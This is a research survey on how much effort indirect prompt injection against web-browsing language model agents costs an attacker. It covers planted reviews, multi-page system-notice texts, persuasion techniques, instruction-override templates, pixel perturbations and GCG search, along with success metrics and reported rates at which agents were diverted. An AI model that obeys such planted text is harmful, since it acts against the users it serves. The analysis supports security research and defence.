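# Attacker cost of prompt injection against web-browsing language model agents

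## How injected text reaches a browsing agent and what the attacker spends

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser for a user, reading pages, clicking, typing and moving between sites until it has done the task the user typed. Many of those pages contain text from strangers, such as forum posts, comments and product reviews. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such content to make an agent that reads it depart from its user's wishes. In direct prompt injection, the instructions arrive in the user's own message. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, credits Greshake and colleagues with first demonstrating indirect prompt injection in 2023.

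Injected text already appears on live websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and identified 58,036 as containing an injection by at least four of six model votes. This count can't be used to estimate how common injections are across the web, because a classifier or a list of text patterns had already flagged every page considered.

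Studies of prompt injection usually report the success rate first. Attacker cost covers what an attacker has to write, where they have to place it, what they have to know, how many attempts they have to make, and how much money they have to spend to reach that rate.

### The agent loop

An agent works in steps. At each step, the software around the model, called the scaffolding, captures the current page and gives it to the model with the user's task and some record of earlier steps. The model answers with an action, the browser carries it out, and the resulting page becomes the input to the next step. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the loop ends when the task is complete, when the agent can make no progress, or when it decides to stop.

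Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, write one step in three lines:

oₜ = O(sₜ)

aₜ = π(g, hₜ, oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state of the website, O turns that state into the observation o that the model receives, g is the user's goal, h is the history of the run, a is the chosen action, and T is the website's response. The agent π includes the model, its prompts, the format in which it receives pages, the actions it can take and its step limit. A measured success rate therefore applies to that whole configuration and may not hold for another product that uses the same model.

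The attacker writes text into a web page, and that text must survive conversion into the form the agent receives. *WebArena* (2023), an early test environment for web agents, offers three forms: the raw HTML source, a screenshot, and the accessibility tree, a compact outline of the elements that matter for displaying the page. An instruction inside an HTML comment reaches an agent that reads the source but never appears in a screenshot. Chen and colleagues warn that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an injection. They checked that each of their injections appeared in every form they supplied, and moved it elsewhere on the page when it did not. An attacker who does not know which form the agent uses cannot make this check.

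How long injected text stays in the model's context after the first reading depends on h, the amount of history the agent keeps. *WASP* tests three scaffoldings. The first shows the model only the current page, its address and the task. The second also keeps up to three past observations, and the third keeps ten screenshots and all the model's earlier output. Planted text that calls for several actions stays in context under the second and third. Under the first, the attacker has to plant the text again on later pages or find another way to carry it from page to page.

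The user's task and the stranger's text thus reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word pieces that the model reads and writes. Scaffolding can label the parts, and developers can train a model to rank page content below the user's message, but nothing forces the model to treat one part as instructions and the other as information. In *WASP*, planted text diverted two OpenAI models trained this way, GPT-4o-mini and o1, in more than half of the cases.

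Those models are old now. Newer ones can often recognise an injection when asked to look for it, but may still follow it during a task. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74.15% of the cases in which a model followed the planted text, it also flagged the page as an attack when classifying it.

### One review, five runs

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that a core part of how a shopping agent selects an action is analysing the item page, which contains reviews from untrusted users. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, also attacks through the review section, aiming to make the agent publish a damaging review of its own.

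Suppose a shopper asks an agent to order a kettle if it costs less than $50 and the reviews are good. Another seller on the site wants the agent to order a tin of his descaling powder. He opens an account and posts a review of the kettle. Most of the review is ordinary praise, but a few sentences present buying his powder as part of buying the kettle. The agent searches for the kettle, opens the item page and receives the price, description and reviews in a single observation. It may then put the kettle in the basket or open the page for the powder.

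Four measures describe what follows. All of them are shares of cases, and for now each case gets one run.

The end-to-end success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the attacker's whole goal, which here is ordering the powder. Researchers can usually check this by applying a rule to the website's final state. Huang and colleagues also require the effect to last until the run ends, and they separately record runs in which it appeared and then vanished.

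The intermediate success rate counts every case in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal at any step. Evtimov and colleagues have a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether the injected text diverted it, so the figure depends partly on the judge. Huang and colleagues record only whether the agent activates the injected button or link, which is a narrower event and needs no judge. The intermediate rate can be much higher than the rate of completed attacks. With pop-ups, agents started to pursue the attacker's goal in 52.4% of runs and achieved it in 17.1%.

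Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent still completes the user's task while the injected text is present. It shows the attack's effect only when compared with the completion rate on clean pages, because agents also fail some tasks without an attack. In the *ANGLER* experiments, the agents completed 61.9% of the users' tasks on clean pages and 44.4% under the adaptive attack, a drop of 17.5 percentage points.

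Dual-goal success requires the agent to achieve both the user's goal and the attacker's in the same run. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the ideal outcome for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because the shopper gets the kettle and has little reason to look further.

Five possible runs of the kettle task score as follows.

| Run | What the agent does | End-to-end | Intermediate | Utility under attack | Dual-goal |
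|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Orders the kettle only | no | no | yes | no |
| B | Puts the powder in the basket, removes it, orders the kettle | no | yes | yes | no |
| C | Orders the powder and stops | yes | yes | no | no |
| D | Orders the powder, then the kettle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E | Opens the powder's page, loses its way, orders nothing | no | yes | no | no |

If these were five cases, the intermediate rate would be 80%, utility under attack 60%, the end-to-end rate 40% and dual-goal success 20%. A paper could report any of these four figures in its abstract. Whether Run D passes the utility test depends on the rule chosen by whoever wrote the checker. It passes if the agent only had to order the kettle, and fails if the agent had to order the kettle and nothing else.

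The dual-goal success rate can't be calculated exactly from the other rates, but they do limit its range. If A is the end-to-end rate and U is utility under attack, the dual-goal rate lies between A + U − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of A and U. For the five runs above, that allows anything from 0% to 40%. *SecPO* (2026) reports a direct count, but for tool-calling agents rather than browsing agents. Those agents also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks.

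Repeated runs further weaken the link between attack success and utility. Best-of-n scoring counts a case as a success if any of n runs succeeds. If A, C and E are three runs of one case, the case scores an end-to-end success because of run C and a utility success because of run A, even though the agent never ordered both products in the same run. A high attack rate alongside high utility under best-of-n is therefore weak evidence of a stealthy attack.

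### What the attacker pays with

The descaling seller has already incurred costs by this point, and more if his first review failed. These costs fall into six kinds.

| Cost | Unit | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | tokens | for each version planted |
| Injection points | places, such as reviews or pages | for each version planted |
| Injection turns | a count, which studies define differently | once, in the design of the attack |
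| Attempts | runs of the target agent | every time |
| Search effort | attacker-model tokens, computing time, money | partly once, partly per attempt |
| Access and knowledge | no common unit; a list of what the attacker can write, see and know | mostly once |

The construction cost of a finished attack consists of its injected text and injection turns, and in money it is close to nothing. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) prices its attack generator at $0.28 per million output tokens, so a 700-token review costs about $0.0002 to write. Token counts matter more because a review form may cap the length, a long review gives moderators and filters more to detect, and a long text may be lost when the page is summarized. Counts from different studies need careful comparison, since two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

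Injection points cost the attacker more per unit. Each review requires an account and perhaps a verified purchase. An attack that relies on text on three pages requires write access to all three, and it fails if the agent skips any of them.

An attempt is one run of the target agent against one version of the text, but studies may count attempts differently. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* calls for an explicit whole number in every reported budget, partly to catch studies that call a five-round exchange with the target "one query". The computing behind each attempt varies even more. In the experiments of *AutoPI* (2026), on tool-calling agents that do not browse, the same two graphics processors produced about 100 attempts a minute with that paper's own method and about two a minute with PIMiner, the attack system from *Agent Against Agent* (2026). The target runs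 once per attempt with either method, so the difference arises on the attacker's side. Comparing the two methods at 50 attempts each would therefore give PIMiner far more computing.

The time a browsing agent takes to run also matters. Huang and colleagues measured between 63.9 and 299.7 seconds per run, depending on the model behind the agent. Run one after another, the 100 runs they allowed per website would take a little under two hours with the fastest model and more than eight with the slowest.

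Some search effort comes before the first attempt on any particular case. An attacker may train a model to write injections, or build up a library of strategies, and use the result many times. If that preparation costs F, serves m cases, and each case then takes k attempts at a price of c, the cost per case is

F/m + k × c

The number of cases can determine which attack method needs fewer queries. *PISmith* (2026), which studies attacks on defended language models rather than web agents, trains its generator with 15,000 queries to the target and then uses ten more per case. Over its 1,700 test cases, that averages about 19 queries each, compared with 43.8 for PAIR, which starts a new search for every case. With only 100 cases, the trained generator would have needed 160 queries each, more than three times as many as PAIR. The two methods break even at roughly 440 cases, so an attacker with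 one target in mind is unlikely to get the low average that the published total implies.

An attacker's access and knowledge are hard to reduce to a single number, so a study can only describe them. The kettle seller has a modest advantage in knowledge. He cannot see the shopper's request, but someone reading kettle reviews is probably thinking of buying one, so he can fit his text to that task without spending more. Someone who posts on a general forum has to guess the task or write less specific text.

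Because of these differences, the success rate alone is a poor guide to danger. Two attacks might each get the powder ordered in 30% of runs. The first is the seller's first draft, a single 90-token review that anyone with an account could post. The second needs text on three pages and took sixty trial runs against a private copy of the shop. A site could obstruct the second attack by limiting who may edit two of those pages, but that wouldn't stop the review.

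Measured success rates on web content vary just as sharply with the attacker's budget. Chen and colleagues took injections found on live pages and ran them unchanged against GPT-5.5, where they succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 65.23%. The lower rate describes an attacker who copies an old text and never revises it. Reaching the higher one takes patience, several strong models and a sandbox that resets after every failure. The kettle seller has no such sandbox on the live site. Each failed attempt leaves a public review behind, and he must wait for another shopper's agent to come by, probably without learning what the last one did.

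## Fixing what the attacker can reach and know

Two attackers' token counts are comparable only if both attackers could write in the same places and knew the same things. The kettle seller's review takes 90 tokens. The shop's owner would need no more to put the same text in the product description, which the seller can't edit, and a seller who had read the shopper's request first would need hardly any more. All three attackers use about the same number of tokens, although the owner can reach every visitor and the informed seller can fit his wording to the task.

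Liu and colleagues define the cost of an attack as the number of pages the attacker writes on and the total tokens of text. Their attacker also knows the layout of the part of the site the user visits, and uses it to plan a route and place text along the way, but the cost doesn't account for this knowledge. Other studies have similar gaps, so anyone comparing their figures first has to fix four choices: where the attacker can write, whether the attacker knows the user's task, what the attacker can see of the model, and what the attacker wants the agent to do.

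### Where the attacker can write

Some tests let the attacker control a whole page. Evtimov and colleagues object that such an attacker has little need for the agent, since someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every visitor, human or agent. They also criticize attacks that lay coloured text over a page, because the papers describing them don't explain how an outsider would get a well-protected site to display the text.

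*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) treats website owners as trusted because attacking their users would damage their reputation. This assumption is reasonable for an established shop but not for a site that exists to defraud people. In *LoginTrap* (2026), the attacker clones legitimate pages, adds a pop-up that asks the agent to log in, and controls the login page behind it. This attacker has no reputation to lose but must first get agents to visit the clone.

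The attacker in *WASP* has much narrower rights. They can open an issue or post a comment on a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and write posts and comments on a copy of the forum Reddit. They can't change the layout, create pop-ups or edit what others have written. The kettle seller has roughly the same rights on the shop's site.

Even this attacker doesn't have to lure the agent to the planted text, because each test starts by sending the agent to the page that holds it. The success rates therefore apply only to agents that have already opened the page. If one in fifty agents opened that page on a live site, a success rate of 10% per visit would be 0.2% per agent.

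Being able to post links can help an attacker. In half of their cases, Evtimov and colleagues put the instruction inside a link, after the "#" sign in its address. Web servers ignore that part, but the agent can still read it in the address after following the link. Links diverted GPT-4o in 61.9% of cases, compared with 23.8% for plain text. But OpenAI's o1 completed the attacker's goal more often with plain text than with links in both of its configurations (23.8% against 9.5% in the first).

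Length limits matter too. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested coding and personal agents rather than browsing agents. It put injections only in places that an arbitrary malicious person could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. The condition on reach is close to the one in *WASP*. But because length was unlimited, an attack that worked in these tests may not fit into a review form that stops at 500 characters.

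### What the attacker wants done

Evtimov and colleagues also object to harmless attacker goals, such as getting an agent to print a particular phrase. They wrote 21 goals that would do damage, including deleting a project, making the attacker an owner of it, and changing the email address on an account. They paired each goal with two easy user tasks, such as upvoting a post, and tested each pair with the injection planted once as plain text and once as a link, which makes 84 cases for each agent configuration.

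The text diverted the agent in 16.7% to 85.7% of cases, depending on the configuration, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in at most 16.7%. o1 had the highest rates of both. It was diverted in 72 cases and completed the attacker's goal in 14. The researchers also labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found what they called "security through incompetence". In nearly half of the labelled runs, its first action served the attacker, but it often then clicked something irrelevant, and sometimes it returned to the user's task.

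These scores are out of date. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reproduced the main techniques from *WASP* and three other papers against frontier models, and none of the 40 attempts worked. Its own multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also failed in all 140 runs with a valid test target. Samples of this size can't rule out rare successes. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as about 7% for the 40 attempts and about 2% for the 140 runs.

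*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which people wrote their own attacks. Against Claude Opus 4.5 operating a computer, 1.1% of chats ended in a successful attack. That is closer to a success rate per attempt than per attacker, since an attacker who fails can start again. Low success rates for known techniques are also weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who revises the text after each failure, as the results on GPT-5.5 in the previous section showed.

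An agent's incompetence is weak protection because it depends on how hard the attacker's goal is to carry out. Liu and colleagues used the goals from *WASP* but simplified the pages on which the agent carries them out, so that a clumsy agent would not be mistaken for a safe one. On the longest GitLab tasks, plain text modelled on *WASP*'s diverted the agent in 22 of 24 cases and achieved the goal in 14, or 64% of the diverted cases, compared with 19% for o1 in the original benchmark. The two experiments used different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the simpler pages alone.

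The kind of goal matters as well as its length. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* distinguishes control-flow hijacking, in which the agent leaves the user's task, from outcome manipulation, in which it stays on the task but reaches the result the attacker prefers. Getting the agent to order descaling powder is hijacking, while using a review to persuade it to choose one kettle over another is manipulation, for which ordinary dishonest praise might be enough. A low token count for manipulation is therefore not evidence that hijacking also takes few tokens.

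### What knowing the user's task is worth

In *WASP*, the attacker plants text claiming that the agent must do something else before it can finish the user's task. One version, which Liu and colleagues call "hijacking", names the task, and the other, which they call "generic", refers to it only in general terms. The rest of the attack stays the same, so the difference in success shows how much knowing the task helps the attacker.

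Evtimov and colleagues compared the two versions on two agents whose system prompts included warnings about injections. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and the 84 cases.

| Agent | Diverted, task named | Diverted, task not named | Goal complete, task named | Goal complete, task not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42 | 27 | 3 | 0 |

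Naming the task clearly helped to divert both agents. Completed attacks were too rare to show whether it also helped the attacker to finish.

The cost table in *WebTrap* lists an average of 185.42 tokens for both the hijacking text and the generic text. An exact match is odd, since naming a task usually takes a few more words, and the link versions differ by three tokens before the agent clicks. But even a perfect count would reflect the attacker's knowledge of the task only as those few extra words. A seller who broke into the shopper's email to learn what she wanted would have no higher a token count than one who guessed.

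The value of this knowledge seems to depend on the tasks. In Liu and colleagues' longest GitLab tasks, the hijacking text achieved the attacker's goal in 14 of 24 single runs and the generic text in 8. That advantage disappears across all repeated runs of the long and medium tasks on both sites, where the published success rates work out to 45 successes in 252 runs for the hijacking text and 48 in 252 for the generic text. In every user task in that experiment, the agent clicks through a site to a particular page and answers a question about it, so general wording may fit almost as well as specific wording.

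This comparison depends on the generic attacker not knowing the user's task, and the paper's appendix is not entirely clear about that. It first lists the task among the information given to the rival attacks, then describes knowledge of the task as extra information that only the hijacking versions have. The second description is probably right, because it is more specific and matches the original design in *WASP*.

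Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr studied the same question in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), using tool-calling agents that do not browse. They found that texts optimised to work across many tasks did at least as well as texts optimised for one known task. They suggest that this is partly because the agent's input already contains much of what the attack needs. Similarly, the kettle seller doesn't have to know the shopper's address to have powder delivered to her, because the agent can find it in her account.

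An evaluator can therefore measure the value of this knowledge only by running both versions on the same cases. This takes twice as many runs, and the result may not hold for other tasks.

### What the attacker can see of the model

Hofer and colleagues distinguish access to the model from knowledge of the task. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate which changes to the text would make the desired output more likely. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the replies.

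On the small open model Qwen3-4B, an attack that used the model's weights succeeded less often than one that did not. GCG, a white-box method that uses gradients to swap one token at a time, succeeded in 24.1% of attacks. TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes candidate texts and another scores them, succeeded in 45.2%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's instability under a reasonable computing budget. A larger budget might narrow it. Attacks they had optimised on small open models also failed to transfer to GPT-5, so access to a stand-in model's weights did not replace querying the target.

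However, the term "black-box" covers attackers who get different amounts of information. In *WASP*, people wrote the injected text in advance, so the attacker never uses the agent's replies. In Hofer and colleagues' version of TAP, the attacking model receives a score, the agent's full response and the tools it called after each attempt. The automated attacker in *BrowseSafe++* receives the agent's final answers and the result of a test of whether the goal was met. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which is not specific to browsing, the attacker also knows which agent it faces and what the task is about, and can inspect the agent's public tools. The kettle seller sees only the orders for powder that come in.

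### An attack without injected text

Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *WebInject*, plant no words on the page. They target agents that work from screenshots, and they edit the page's source code so that the browser displays slightly different colours. The attacker looks for a change δ to the page's pixels that makes the model choose a particular action. In simplified form, the problem is

minimise Σ −log Pr(a\* | p, S(I + δ), H), with |δ| ≤ ε for every colour value

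Here a\* is the action the attacker wants, p is the user's request, I is the original page, S is the conversion from pixels to the screenshot the model receives, and H is the history of earlier actions. The sum runs over the requests, histories and monitors the attacker expects. The attacker doesn't know the real request, so the researchers used a language model to write ten plausible ones for each page. They also trained a neural network to imitate how a monitor's colour profile alters the screenshot.

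The limit ε was 16/255, so no colour value could change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Earlier studies generally treat a change of that size as too small for people to notice. The search took 2,500 rounds of optimisation using the model's weights. On five open models, the attack produced the exact action in 96.3% to 97.5% of cases, while the best pop-up containing written instructions reached 34.5%. The action was normally a single click at a randomly chosen point, so these rates can't be compared with the end-to-end rates in *WASP*. Wang and colleagues did not test closed models, and they acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to edit the source of a highly trusted site such as Amazon.

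This attack injects no tokens, so a table of injected tokens would make it look like the least demanding of all. But the attacker needs control of the page source, access to the weights, computing for the search, and good guesses about requests and monitors. The limit ε partly resembles a length limit for text, since a larger value gives the attacker more room but makes the change easier to see, though a value such as 16/255 can't be converted into tokens. Success rose to nearly 100% as the researchers raised ε from 4/255 to 32/255. Evtimov and colleagues' objection also applies here, because someone who can run code on a page can usually read what visitors type into it.

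The four browsing studies show how little the conditions behind published cost figures have in common.

| Study | What the attacker can write | Knowledge of the user's task | Access to the model | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues, main test | posts, comments and links | exact | none beyond black-box | a harmful change or leak, often over several actions |
| Liu and colleagues | text on up to three pages | general type only | none needed | similar goals on simplified pages, then the user's task |
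| *LoginTrap* | whole cloned pages | none | none | the agent enters sensitive information |
| Wang and colleagues | page source code | ten guesses per page | full weights | one exact action |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, and classifies indirect prompt injection as external and black-box. Those two labels would fit the first three rows of the table equally well, so a cost study needs more specific ones.

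### What a study has to state

Before anyone can interpret a cost figure, the study behind it should state:

- **Write access:** every place the attacker can write, who else could write there, any length limit, and whether links or code are allowed.
- **Exposure:** whether the test sends the agent to the planted text or leaves it to find the page.
- **Task knowledge:** whether the attacker knows the exact request, its general type or nothing, with results for more than one level if possible.
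- **Site knowledge:** which pages and routes the attacker can inspect beforehand.
- **Model access:** whether the attacker has the weights or system prompt, and exactly what comes back after each attempt.
- **Goal:** how many actions it takes, whether the researchers simplified the pages, and what counts as success.
- **Persistence:** how long the text stays up and how many agents can read it.
- **Costs other than text:** pixel limits, code, computing and any training before the attack.

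## Counting the injected text

The injected text may be the easiest part of an attacker's effort to measure, because it is written down and anyone can count it, but counts for different attacks don't always include the same things. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues compared their own attack, WebTrap, with six others on the same web tasks and listed an average token count for each. The averages run from 185 to more than 3,200 tokens, and much of that range comes from differences in what each average includes.

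Their main target was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open model from 2025, and they tested it on simple static websites they built. In the user's part of each site, such as a travel-booking service, a page has at most two buttons leading onward and one leading back. The user asks a question whose answer is on a page 6, 8 or 10 clicks from the start. A single button there opens a restricted area, a cut-down GitLab or Reddit with only the pages needed for one attacker goal from *WASP*. There are 24 GitLab cases and 18 Reddit cases at each route length.

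The attacker therefore has to tell the agent how to get from the travel pages to the restricted area and what to do there. Both instructions take up tokens whichever method the attacker uses.

### How the compared attacks build their text

| Attack | How the attacker builds the text | Average tokens listed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | one fixed template | 185.42 |
| Hijacking text | one fixed template that names the user's task | 185.42 |
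| Combined Attack | one fixed template that overrides earlier instructions | 187.75 |
| Generic link, not clicked | a fixed template inside a link's address | 251.67 |
| Hijacking link, not clicked | the same, naming the user's task | 254.67 |
| WebTrap | three generated texts on three pages | 686.25 |
| TopicAttack | one generated text imitating a conversation | 905.83 |
| Generic link, clicked | as above, after the agent follows the link | 3,258.08 |
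| Hijacking link, clicked | as above, after the agent follows the link | 3,276.42 |

The first three attacks need no language model. The attacker fills in a template with the goal and the directions, and inserts the resulting text in one place. Combined Attack adds a sentence from a small library, written as if the user had changed their mind or withdrawn the earlier request.

TopicAttack also plants all its text in one place, but uses GPT-4o to write it. The text includes a made-up conversation of five exchanges that starts with the subject of the page and gradually moves to the attacker's goal, so that the goal seems to follow from what came before. These exchanges account for much of the length.

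The link attacks put a template into a link's address, as in *WASP*, so an agent that follows the link reads the text again at every later step. The agent rarely clicked the links in these experiments.

WebTrap spreads its text along a route. A short program finds the shortest path from the start page to the page with the restricted area's entrance. It places the first text at the start, the second about two thirds of the way along and the third at the entrance. The language model Hermes-4-405b writes each text to fit the page it will appear on, in the style of a system notice:

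1. The first text only gives directions to the page that holds the second. It doesn't mention the attacker's goal.
2. The second presents the goal as something the agent has to finish before the user's task, and gives directions to the third.
3. The third tells the agent to enter the restricted area, carry out the goal, come back and finish what the user asked for. The attacker can't see inside the restricted area, so this text includes a guess at the steps and tells the agent to adapt them to what it finds.

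Liu and colleagues print one complete example for a route of seven clicks. Its three texts are roughly 50, 130 and 265 words long, and the last is well over half of the total. The kettle seller couldn't copy this design with a single review.

### What the token column counts

In their threat model, Liu and colleagues count the tokens in the injected text. In the appendix, they describe the averages as counts of the tokens the attacker's model consumed to generate that text. These definitions can't both be right for the whole table, because a fixed template needs no attacker's model and should have a count of zero under the second definition.

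The column most likely follows the first definition, the length of the finished text. The printed WebTrap example is about 450 words, which a typical tokenizer would split into perhaps 600 to 700 tokens, close to the listed average of 686.25. The figure would be much higher if it also included the input to the attacker's model, since the instructions for the third text alone run to several hundred words before the page content is added. It's unclear whether the count includes the block of formatting that WebTrap wraps around each text before planting it.

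The clicked links are an exception, because their figures seem to count the same text again each turn the agent reads it, though the attacker writes it only once. Dividing 3,276.42 tokens by the 13.33 turns that Liu and colleagues assign to a clicked link gives about 246, which is near the 254.67 listed for the same link before the click. The match is approximate: naming the user's task adds three tokens to the unclicked link, which should make a difference of 40 tokens over 13.33 turns, but the two clicked figures differ by 18. Still, about 250 tokens is the better estimate for an attacker comparing methods. That is less than half of WebTrap's count, whereas the table's figure for a clicked link is nearly five times WebTrap's.

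The table also treats rereading inconsistently. The agent in these experiments keeps its history, so it rereads WebTrap's first text at later steps, but the table counts that text only once.

The web averages seem to cover only the 24 GitLab cases, at a single route length, though Liu and colleagues don't state this. Allowing for rounding, every figure in the web column gives a whole number of tokens when multiplied by 24, such as 4,450 for generic text and 16,470 for WebTrap. Several figures don't when multiplied by 42, the combined number of GitLab and Reddit cases. The separate averages for agents that browse files also give whole numbers when multiplied by 20, the number of cases in that test. If the web averages do cover only GitLab, they don't show how much text the Reddit attacks took.

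The goal and the route make up a good part of each count. On the file-browsing test, Combined Attack averages 118.45 tokens, about 69 fewer than on the web. If the fixed wording is about equally long in both tests, the goal and route must account for at least 69 of the 187.75 tokens on the web. A study with simpler goals or shorter routes would therefore report fewer tokens for the same method.

Liu and colleagues also don't say which tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, they used. The target model is DeepSeek's, while Hermes wrote WebTrap's text and GPT-4o wrote TopicAttack's. If they counted each text with the tokenizer of the model that wrote it, the figures for WebTrap and TopicAttack are in different units. The difference is probably small for ordinary English but could be larger for web addresses and for names joined by underscores, which are common in the GitLab goals.

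### Whether more text helps

TopicAttack has the longest planted text in the table but almost never achieved the attacker's goal, so length alone isn't enough to make an attack succeed. The table can't show much more about the effect of length, because the attacks also differ in wording, placement and number of pages.

Removing part of an attack is a better test, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of length. Liu and colleagues ran WebTrap with each of its three texts removed in turn, on the GitLab cases with the longest routes. The complete attack succeeded in 16 of 24 single runs. It succeeded in 8 without the first text, 9 without the second and 3 without the third. The first text makes up about an eighth of the words in the printed example, yet removing it halved the success rate. This is probably because the first text steers the agent to the pages that hold the other two, and an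 agent that leaves the route before then never reads them.

The shortened attacks also disrupted the user's task more. The agent completed it in 18 of 24 runs under the full attack, but in 4 or fewer when any of the three texts was missing. The remaining texts may have still diverted the agent from the task without giving it complete instructions for returning to it.

**Position and share of the page.** Some of the clearest evidence on where to put the text comes from tool-calling agents rather than web agents. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, planted injections in the output of tools such as email, calendar and banking programs. Most of their detailed tests used GPT-4o, so the success rates are history, but the measurements are still a useful model. They defined the position of an injection as

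M / N

where N is the number of tokens the tool returns and M is the token at which the injection ends. If the kettle page has 3,000 tokens and the seller's 90-token review ends at token 2,700, its position is 0.9. Injections near the end of the output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%.

An attacker can get a better position for the injected text without adding tokens. If a shop lists its newest reviews last, a seller can put his review at the end of the list by posting it late. This doesn't work if the shop lists the newest reviews first, and a longer review won't move to the end either.

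Attacks succeeded in 92% of cases in one of the four *AgentDojo* environments, a workplace messaging service. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this may be because the attacker controlled a large share of what the tools returned there. This explanation is untested, since the environments also differ in their tools and tasks. If it holds, the length of the page matters as well as the length of the injection. For example, the seller's review makes up 3% of a 3,000-token page but 30% of a 300-token one.

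Debenedetti and colleagues compared four templates. Three were about a line long and succeeded in 3.7% to 5.7% of cases. The fourth was several lines long, written as a personal message from the user to the model, and succeeded in 47.7%. (One appendix table gives 57.7%, which conflicts with the paper's other results.) A second test makes length an unlikely explanation for the difference. The message succeeded in 47.7% of cases with the right names for both user and model, 45.8% with no names, and only about 23% with one wrong name, even though a wrong name takes about as many tokens as the right one.

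In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the length of the injected text nearly constant and varied other parts of the attack. They planted the texts in copies of six popular sites, including Amazon and Gmail, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link. The texts averaged 787 characters, with a standard deviation of 98. The average is probably around 200 tokens, similar to the single texts in the *WebTrap* comparison.

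Each text used one of seven persuasion techniques. Appeals to what others had done produced 18.1% of all successful attacks, while appeals to a shared identity produced 10.4%. Because each technique appeared equally often, these shares correspond to success rates of roughly 32% and 18%, averaged over six models. Attacks with a button succeeded more than three times as often as attacks with a link. Mentioning a detail of the user's task, such as the calendar event the user had asked about, multiplied the success rate by up to nearly six.

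These gains require few or no extra tokens, but they do require access or information that the attacker may not have. The kettle seller can post a review and perhaps a link, but adding a button would take far more control over the page than most shops give their reviewers. To mention a detail of the task, he would have to know or guess it. Hardly any of these texts would fit into a review form with a 500-character limit, so length alone would stop him on some sites.

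An attacker can also plant the same text many times. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before answering. The model received a question and a web page containing the answer, together with planted instructions to output a particular word instead. The model only had to answer the question, not click through a site, and the attacker's goal was harmless.

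On a single page, more copies made the attack easier. But when the model received a series of pages, going from 1 copy to 256 (5,120 tokens for a 20-token instruction) did not substantially raise the success rate. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that other messages between the last page and the final answer may have weakened the effect. That would fit *AgentDojo*'s finding that text near the end of a tool's output works best, although neither team tested the two explanations together.

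The benefit of repetition also depended on how long the model reasoned. With more reasoning, the success rate on single pages fell to zero in most settings. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic problems, where the attacker filled a passage the model was told to ignore with examples of wrong answers. Longer passages worked better, but at any given length the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. A finding that extra text helps the attacker therefore applies only to the model and reasoning setting tested.

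**Optimised text.** In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) used GCG to find strings that redirect a web agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. GCG is the token-swapping search that Hofer and colleagues also tested. The agent read pages as accessibility trees. Johnson, Pham and Le reasoned that an attacker who can hide a string with transparent lettering or page styling has little reason to keep it short. They therefore tested whether a longer string would make the search faster, and found no sign that it did on five websites with ten user tasks each.

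This result concerns the time needed to find a string. Johnson and colleagues did not test whether longer strings succeed more often once found. The string's initial content affected the search more than its length did. When the initial string included the action the researchers wanted the agent to take, the search reliably took less than an hour, compared with several hours under standard settings.

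Measuring the effect of extra tokens requires varying the length of the injected text while keeping everything else fixed. For the kettle review, that could mean writing versions of 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens with the same goal, each ending at the same position on a page of the same total length. Two series would be needed, one lengthened with ordinary praise for the kettle and the other with further reasons to buy the powder. If success rises only in the second series, the attacker benefits from the added arguments and needs the extra length only to make them.

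### Text written and text read

A usable count keeps what the attacker writes separate from what the agent reads. Suppose an attack has several planted texts, where text i has wᵢ tokens and appears in nᵢ of the inputs the model receives during a run. Then

text written = Σ wᵢ

text read = Σ nᵢ × wᵢ

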